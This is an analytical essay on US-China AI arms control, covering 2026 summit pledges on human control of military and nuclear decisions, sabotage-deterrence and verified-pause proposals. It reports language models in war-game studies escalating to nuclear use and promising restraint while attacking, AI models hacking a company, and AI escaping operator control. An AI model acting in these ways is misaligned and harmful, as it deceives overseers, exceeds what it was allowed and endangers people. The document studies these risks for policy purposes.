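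Talks between the two governments went better. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Wire China noted unconfirmed American press reports that autonomous weapons were one of three AI topics on the agenda, along with unexpected behaviour by AI systems and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

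Xi visited Washington in September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The White House announced the same dialogue and channel, using "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

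Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives a second version from the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's official account, which the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone published as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to be "always under human control" but does not mention military decisions.

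| | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Testing, training and an off switch for military AI | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | General principles and human control of nuclear use | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | Agreed in writing | Agreed in writing |
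| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Human responsibility for weapons that use AI | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Agreed in writing | Agreed in writing |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | No mention in the official account |

Bessent's two versions of the promise would permit different uses of AI. If an officer sends out a thousand drones that each pick their own targets, the officer has kept the second version, because a human launched the operation. Under the first version, somebody would have to take part in each drone's decision to attack. The American strikes on Iran, in which people approved targets that software had recommended, would satisfy both versions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge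 of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### What a promise can do without inspectors

A promise that nobody can check may still change what each side expects. If American planners believe that Chinese officers will always have to approve a nuclear launch, they have less reason to fear an instant attack by a machine or to build a machine that could respond to one. Because this effect depends on each side believing the other, it weakens as relations get worse.

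Pledges can also help people inside a government who already want restraint. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. An American officer who objects to an automated system can cite that law as well as the Lima statement. A Chinese officer can quote Xi on nuclear weapons, but for the Shenzhen understanding could cite only an American television interview with a finance minister.

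The incident channel is of more practical use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). If the models had broken into a Chinese military network instead, Beijing might well have taken it for an American attack. A quick call could explain the accident before China retaliated. At Anzio in 1944, a German commander believed his enemy's explanation that a cloud of poison gas was an accident.

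But a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code software to spy on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. A rival that remembers cases like this will want evidence, such as records of what the AI did and who instructed it. The two governments have not said whether they would share any.

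A crisis channel also helps only if the other side answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the US defence secretary tried to telephone his Chinese counterpart, who declined to talk. The AI channel was easy to agree on for the same reasons as the 1963 hotline. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

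A promise alone cannot hold back an army that expects to gain a lot by breaking it. As with poison gas, it works best when the army would gain little anyway. A country whose submarines can already retaliate would gain very little from letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons, and doing so would frighten its own leaders. AI that finds targets faster than the enemy can would give an army a much larger advantage. So the same kind of promise is likely to work better for nuclear launches than for targeting, even if officials word both equally firmly.

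### Who controls a nuclear launch?

A decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a longer process. Satellites and radars look for missiles, analysts judge whether a warning is real, and advisers give the leader options. If the leader orders a launch, crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out. AI could take over part of any of these steps.

The Lima statement covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. The clause that the United States dropped from its declaration in 2023 was broader, covering actions that inform the decision or carry it out. A president could read an AI-written summary of an AI-generated warning, pick from an AI-generated list of options, and still keep the Lima pledge. Kimball (2026) raises this concern in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, because leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, and an algorithm's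 list may leave out more creative ways to end a crisis.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the pledge leaves open. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years, and an officer must confirm each alarm before it goes further. An officer who has ten minutes, separate evidence from another radar and a habit of doubting the system might catch 99 false alarms out of 100, so one would get through about every 1,000 years. An officer who has two minutes and has never seen the system make a mistake might catch only half. A false alarm would then get through every 20 years, 50 times as often, even though a human is in control in both cases.

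Someone outside the country could hardly tell these two officers apart, because the difference lies in software, training and working habits, which satellites cannot see. New START's inspectors could count warheads under covers, but there is no similar way to show that a person can overrule a command system while keeping the system's secrets hidden. A government would have good reason to refuse an inspection, because a rival that understood how launch orders travel would know how to block them. Even if it allowed one, it could change the software afterward.

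The Soviet "dead hand", which its builders called Perimeter, entered service in 1985, but outsiders learned how it worked only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. People would therefore still make the final decision, although Soviet planners had considered a version without them. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret even though a machine that guarantees retaliation can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, perhaps because its main purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders that they didn't have to fire at the first warning.

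Human control of nuclear launches would also not prevent a conventional attack from starting a nuclear war. Kimball warns that AI-guided weapons could hit sites linked to a rival's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation, and says that India attacked Pakistan in this way in 2025. India has denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site. If Pakistan had believed that India had hit one, a person could have ordered a nuclear response, which would have been consistent with the Lima pledge.

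### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied what AI might do in a leader's place by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a simulated world of eight invented countries. In each run, copies of one model controlled all eight. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from sending a message or opening talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The models faced three scenarios, one that began peacefully, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

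All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even in the peaceful scenario. A few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its output included "We have it! Let's use it" as one reason for a nuclear attack.

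These models are now far out of date, and the last one was never meant for the public. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played in pairs as leaders of two nuclear-armed states, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint while attacking. Actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents that sometimes made an action more violent than the one the model had chosen.

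In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. Attacks on the scale of all-out nuclear war occurred, but rarely. No model ever surrendered or made concessions, even when losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly cautious in games with no fixed end, but it could escalate sharply as a deadline approached.

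That last result bears on real crises, where leaders may believe they have only minutes to decide. The other results are harder to apply outside the games. A model faces no consequences if its country is destroyed in a game, and it may respond as if the crisis were a contest to win. The games also listed nuclear use as an option, which could make it seem more normal than it would to a president. Neither study tested human players in the same scenarios, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. Real leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons in every crisis since 1945, but people playing war games have often been more reckless.

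A staff officer is much more likely to ask a language model for options in a crisis than to let one order a nuclear strike, which nobody is known to be planning. If the model leaves out retreat and compromise, as Payne's players did, the leader may never see those options. The studies cannot show that today's models would do this, but they give both governments a good reason to test any model before using it in a crisis. The Lima pledge does not require such tests.

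### Do the two governments fear the same thing?

Washington and Beijing both seem to fear accidental escalation. That fear best explains why their only written promises concern nuclear launches, a channel for incidents, and crisis communication between their armed forces.

The US and China have more trouble agreeing about the risk of losing control of AI itself. In Washington in September, Xi said they had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". That morning, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

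Trump's position seems to have shifted a little since. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting he said some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. On the day of the meeting, however, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders were still far apart on wider rules. Xi's words may be partly tactical. Roytburg notes that they let Beijing present itself as the responsible power while it seeks looser American controls on advanced chips and builds its own 29-country organisation for AI cooperation.

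Fear of falling behind is easier to find. When Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in an interview, he also said that US companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. Chinese state media and commentators, quoted by Asia Times (2026), said Washington had asked for AI talks because it was afraid of losing the race. American opponents of an agreement say China is interested for the same reason. When each side thinks the other wants limits out of weakness, an offer to negotiate looks like a reason to push ahead.

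The two governments have also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the first AI dialogue, held under Biden, mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The American side wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If China still sees the dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations, it may suspend the talks over a dispute about Taiwan or trade, when an AI incident would be most dangerous.

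### Binding limits or a bigger lead?

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, argues that a "human in the loop" is necessary but not enough, because nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what it means and face no consequences for ignoring it. Kimball wants them to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their officials should report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, subject to independent audits. The states could also give up plans to retaliate before enemy warheads arrive, and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop an AI system from taking steps towards nuclear use.

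That last proposal may be the most valuable, because a leader with hours to decide would need AI less and could take time to question it. The audits seem the least realistic. Kimball does not explain who would carry them out, and neither China nor the United States seems likely to show its launch software to anyone the other would trust. Regular reports would be easier, and having to describe its safeguards in public might at least help a government notice which ones it lacked.

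Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose this approach. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute that has long been sceptical of arms control, they argue that China wants limits on AI because it expects to cheat while American courts and companies obey the rules, and because it is behind in important areas and a general slowdown would help it catch up. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations of nuclear treaties.

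They also think verification is close to impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document and then help with a cyberattack, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (According to a footnote, Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, and they edited it.) They would rather deny China what it needs to build advanced AI, such as chips, manufacturing tools and skilled workers, while the United States moves as fast as it can. They cite estimates that these bottlenecks will last five to ten years.

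The paper's argument is strong against a treaty that would cap AI capabilities, since a hidden breach could bring a large advantage. It is much weaker against a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, because China would gain little by secretly breaking that promise and the United States would give up nothing it wants by keeping it. The paper's own evidence also weakens the case for its alternative, denying China restricted chips. It describes a scheme in Singapore that allegedly disguised where servers with these chips were going, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. If the United States can't reliably track physical chips, it can't be sure of keeping them from China. Even if denial works for ten years, the two countries will eventually face each other with similar AI and perhaps no habit of talking about it.

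Britain has proposed an agreement that would include more countries. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks would go beyond anything Washington and Beijing have accepted. But the compact is so far only a plan, and it concerns AI in general. After A Coruña, there is little reason to expect either government to sign a detailed text about its armed forces.

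Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could ask their governments to publish matching English and Chinese texts of the Shenzhen understanding, and to define a "major" operation and what a human must do to be "involved". They could also repeat the Lima pledge and extend it to the warnings and options that a leader sees before deciding. None of this would require inspectors, and officers in both countries could cite the published text.

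## The proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by threats of sabotage

The United States and China have promised to keep people in charge of certain weapons, but neither has promised to limit how capable its AI becomes. In March 2025 three Americans suggested that threats of sabotage could impose such a limit without a treaty, an idea they called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). A state that sought dominance through superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. Governments could start making such threats quickly, because they already have spies and hackers. But sabotage would probably delay a determined state rather than stop it, and a mistaken attack could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

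### From spying to air strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. If one country automated its research six months before its rival and then advanced ten times as fast, it would make five years' progress in those six months. It might use that lead to build weapons its rival couldn't resist, or lose control of the AI it had built.

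Under MAIM, rivals would respond in steps, beginning with espionage and then covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a new model. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would give the other government a chance to back down.

The proposal describes deterrence by threats of sabotage as close to the situation that already exists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons. The most advanced AI needs huge data centres, which are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber forces already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology.

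States certainly have some of the means of sabotage, but there is less sign that anyone feels deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. The companies would be unlikely to do so this openly if they expected foreign governments to wreck the attempt. Wildeford and Delaney also complain, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, that the original paper left it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation.

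The proposal includes measures to prevent panic. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and how they would respond. They would learn to distinguish projects aimed at dominance from data centres that run ordinary chatbots. Companies would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a race. Later, inspections and devices that report where chips are could replace some spying.

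### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War balance in which both superpowers had second-strike capability. MAIM would work quite differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| When rivals respond | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
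| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if the conflict escalates |
| How rivals notice | Satellites and radar detect missiles | Spies and inspectors must work out what computers are doing |
| What keeps the threat believable | Weapons that survive an attack | Data centres that stay vulnerable |

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, while a state that ignores the threat loses at most about the same. If sabotage might fail, the state may as well carry on with its programme.

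The formula for when an attack is worthwhile also shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a state. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the state and that it would lose 4 if its project were ruined. It should try unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 96%. Now suppose that sabotage would also carry a 10% risk of a nuclear war in which the state would lose 1,000. Its expected loss from sabotage rises to 104, and a chance of about 49% is enough to deter it. The threat is therefore much stronger if sabotage could lead to nuclear war, but it is also harder to believe, because the saboteur would run the same risk.

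Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. And if it ignored warnings and hid its work, others would learn how dangerous its intentions were. These benefits are real, but they only slow a race and help others learn about it, and evidence of dangerous intentions could easily convince a rival to attack.

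### Could anyone carry out the threat?

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the RAND commentary's main doubt about whether threats of sabotage are credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A cyberattack would be easier, but Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they weren't sure that superintelligence would bring dominance.

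Sabotage may also do too little damage. David Abecassis gives examples in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Developers who discover tampering with a model can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If an attack permanently disabled 11% of a project's chips, a year's computing would take about six weeks longer. In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

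Cutting off the electricity might not work either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, studied whether American authorities could shut down an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent incidents, data centres lost grid power and kept running on backup power. A foreign saboteur would therefore have to disable the generators too.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard, because it doesn't require a state to retaliate after an attack and so needs no force that can survive one. A developer may also be deterred without knowing who would sabotage its project. That answers part of the objection, but secrecy creates another danger, because a government whose data centre fails for unknown reasons may blame the wrong country or treat an accident as an attack.

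Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which show that states sometimes attack a rival's technology before it is ready. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But none of these targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and in the early 1960s it considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it. The Iranian case is also a warning, because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran five months after Hendrycks and Khoja wrote.

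### Seeing the project and drawing the line

MAIM requires each government to know roughly how close its rival is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that this is possible. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to observe. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less computing than its American competitors. Work on AI is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for an intelligence agency to understand it. Even successful spying causes trouble, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help a state catch up.

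An agency could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or raise the alarm over a harmless project. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rival secretly starts a recursion in any given year. Intelligence agencies would detect it 90% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about 15% of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually destroy a harmless project.

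Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause a war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect the threat of sabotage to make governments more willing to open their projects to inspection. MIRI's essay argues that this is circular, because a state would need a credible threat to get inspections, but can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see. The state could instead threaten other targets until its rival allowed inspections, but that would be blackmail, which governments have good reasons to resist.

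A state must also decide what it won't tolerate. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that a milder form of this may have begun, since AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. If people gradually do less of the research, a rival may be unable to say when the line was crossed. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

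Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can be vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has brought down its power grid. Laws also use terms such as "reasonable" without defining them. The power grid is an imperfect comparison, however, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whatever the threshold for retaliation, while two governments might disagree in good faith about whether a laboratory had automated its research.

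Governments may also have very little time to respond. Abecassis considers it plausible that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, which would leave time to act. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so a cautious government might not want to rely on the longer estimate.

MIRI's essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to take the forbidden step without crossing the line, and others must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. Rivals must have the ability and the will to carry out their threat. The expected punishment must outweigh the gain, and the state they want to deter must care about what it stands to gain and lose. Abecassis thinks MAIM fails most clearly on the red line and would move it much earlier, to the point where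 a state makes advanced chips or gathers large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals can see a chip factory long before they can judge what a model might do. With this earlier line, governments would have to forgo some useful AI as well.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would use such threats to enforce a negotiated limit on AI development. States could use force, such as a narrowly targeted air strike, only as a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and would have to stop once they had removed the threat. A written rule would make an attack less surprising, but attacking a nuclear power outside the treaty would be just as dangerous.

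### Would it deter a war or start one?

A nuclear state with second-strike capability can wait fairly safely in a crisis. Under MAIM, waiting could be fatal, because a rival that completed its project might be able to block any later attack. Mazarr therefore argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the nuclear balance, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

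*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point with a formal model. In its nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is what the state loses by making the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If π is one half, D is 1,000 and I is 10, the gain must be greater than 1,020. If the state would lose 500 by waiting, because its rival would come to dominate it, the gain must be greater than 20.

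The most important point in dispute is the model's assumption that the first country to control human-level AI would dominate all others. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Fearon's essay is in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Wildeford and Delaney add that China could keep up by stealing an American AI model. One defender of MAIM replied under their article that such a theft would itself be a kind of maiming attack, because it would narrow the gap.

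Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describe what would push a state towards one. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

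Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. This makes a preventive war less likely, but the fear on which MAIM depends is also largely missing. That could change quickly if one country's AI were plainly improving itself. They argue that a rival might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba. They also think an AI race would make a war over Taiwan more likely, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

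So MAIM could be weakest while leaders are calm and most dangerous once they are frightened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that deterrence would work only if both sides already believed that a project could provoke an attack, and someone might be unaware of that. They don't reject MAIM, however, because an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater.

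### How long could it last?

Even if sabotage worked today, better technology would gradually undermine it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that attacks on large data centres would not stop improvements in algorithms and chips. Suppose these improvements cut the number of chips needed for a given model by two thirds each year. A project that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 400 in five years, and a state could hide those in an ordinary building. Developers may also learn to train a model across many small sites, and AI could help them find and repair the weaknesses that a cyberattack would exploit. If covert methods stopped working, rival states could sabotage a project only with missiles.

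Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can rely on a system of verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer. But they worry that long hostility could make AI less safe, because each side would want AI that is good at gaining power over its rival, and such a system might be harder to control.

In 2026 RAND researchers proposed nearly the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, hide and protect their own so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja regard heavy protection as dangerous because it could let a state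 finish a bid for dominance undisturbed.

The choice between threatening sabotage and protecting projects from it depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with years between a discovery and a usable weapon. In that case no single moment would justify an attack, and protected projects would make both sides calmer. If AI that does its own AI research could produce a decisive lead within months, a protected project would be much more frightening. Faster research wouldn't necessarily produce a lead that quickly, because a new weapon would still have to be tested and manufactured.

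*Demonstrating Restraint* describes two weaknesses in a promise by the United States not to abuse superintelligence. Any penalty the country agrees to now for breaking its word might seem trivial compared with the power it could gain later. Even if rivals trusted today's American leaders, they would also have to trust their successors, or the same leaders after they had gained enormous power. Public commitments would therefore work better if rivals could also protect themselves.

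### Drones and targeting software

MAIM would not restrain most of the military AI now in use. A drone that steers itself to a target doesn't need a data centre once its software is ready. Targeting systems such as Maven use models that already exist, so they would keep running even if work on more powerful models stopped. A red line on chips might slow later improvements, but armies could still use today's models for more tasks.

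The threat of sabotage might even speed up the development of military AI for cyber operations, since each side would want to get better at breaking into the other's computers and defending its own. An attack could also have wider effects than its planners intended. Armed forces increasingly rely on commercial AI models, and if a data centre that trained new models also ran an army's targeting software, a strike on it would look like the start of a war.

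## The proposal of a verified pause, and how long it could hold

The United States and China could agree to pause their AI projects and let each other verify the pause, instead of threatening to sabotage each other's projects. If both fear losing control of superintelligence, both could gain, because neither would have to stop alone. Researchers have written two detailed designs for such an agreement, and inspectors could probably learn within a few years how to check large data centres. How long a pause would last is less clear. In the main example of an economic model from November 2026, adequate monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months, but one of the designs calls for a pause of 60 months.

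### Two designs

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the stricter design. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. Its main limits apply to training, when developers use large numbers of chips to create a model. Nobody could use more than 10^24 calculations to train a model, and anyone using more than 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI.

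The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 chips would reach the lower limit in 18 days and the upper one in about five years. Better algorithms can produce more capable AI with the same number of calculations, so the treaty would also restrict some AI research, and inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. MIRI accepts that the world would give up some useful AI, that the United States would lose its lead and that inspections might leak secrets.

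The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published its Plan A in July 2026. Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. Companies publish their research and keep improving AI up to a limit that both governments raise together. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, both countries pause. They spend five years using that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and build it in 2040.

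MIRI would stop AI development before AI could automate AI research, whereas Plan A would let countries enjoy many more of AI's benefits first. That might make Plan A easier to accept, but a government that broke the agreement could immediately set millions of expert-level AI systems to work on superintelligence. The group behind Plan A gives it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

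### How inspectors would check

Both designs start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, because advanced AI requires it. The best chips are also expensive, and only a few factories can make them.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two governments would use this. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces, so they would be hard to hide. The governments would then move nearly all their chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could inspect.

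Auditors would also have to find out what the chips were being used for, since the same chip can serve customers or train a forbidden model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing special monitoring hardware in data centres. The two sides would also build a data centre that both trusted, where software could check confidential records without revealing them. Inspectors could, for example, repeat a small part of a declared training run there and see whether the results matched.

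Verification technology that rivals could rely on doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that developing it will take a few years of serious effort, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates one or two years. Kokotajlo estimates that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. At that price, cost alone should not prevent an agreement.

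A state could still withdraw its cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to catch violations and how a state might evade them. Some methods need little or no access to the suspected state, some need its permission, and others depend on rules about the chips. If a state turned inspectors away, satellites might still find its data centres, but their images can't show what the chips inside are computing.

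The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government might use the rest to train a secret military AI, but the group calculates that it would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. The government could be much faster if it tampered with the monitoring hardware in a declared data centre, because it would have far more chips to use.

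Inspectors could also measure computing power more easily than they could judge what a finished model can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement shows in advance what harm an AI system might do.

These methods also would not work well for weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would face severe political obstacles, so a verified pause might hold back the most advanced AI without restricting armed drones.

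### When monitoring costs too much

A pause can fail even if inspectors know how to check it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models one between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. The model gives each country the same values for the four possible outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
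| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Each country prefers a joint pause (worth 2.5) to a race (worth 1.0), but would gain most by cheating without being caught in time (worth 3.2). If inspectors do catch the cheating in time, the cheater's rival resumes development and both countries end up in a race. If the chance of this is p, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p on average, which is less than the 2.5 from a joint pause if p is above 32%.

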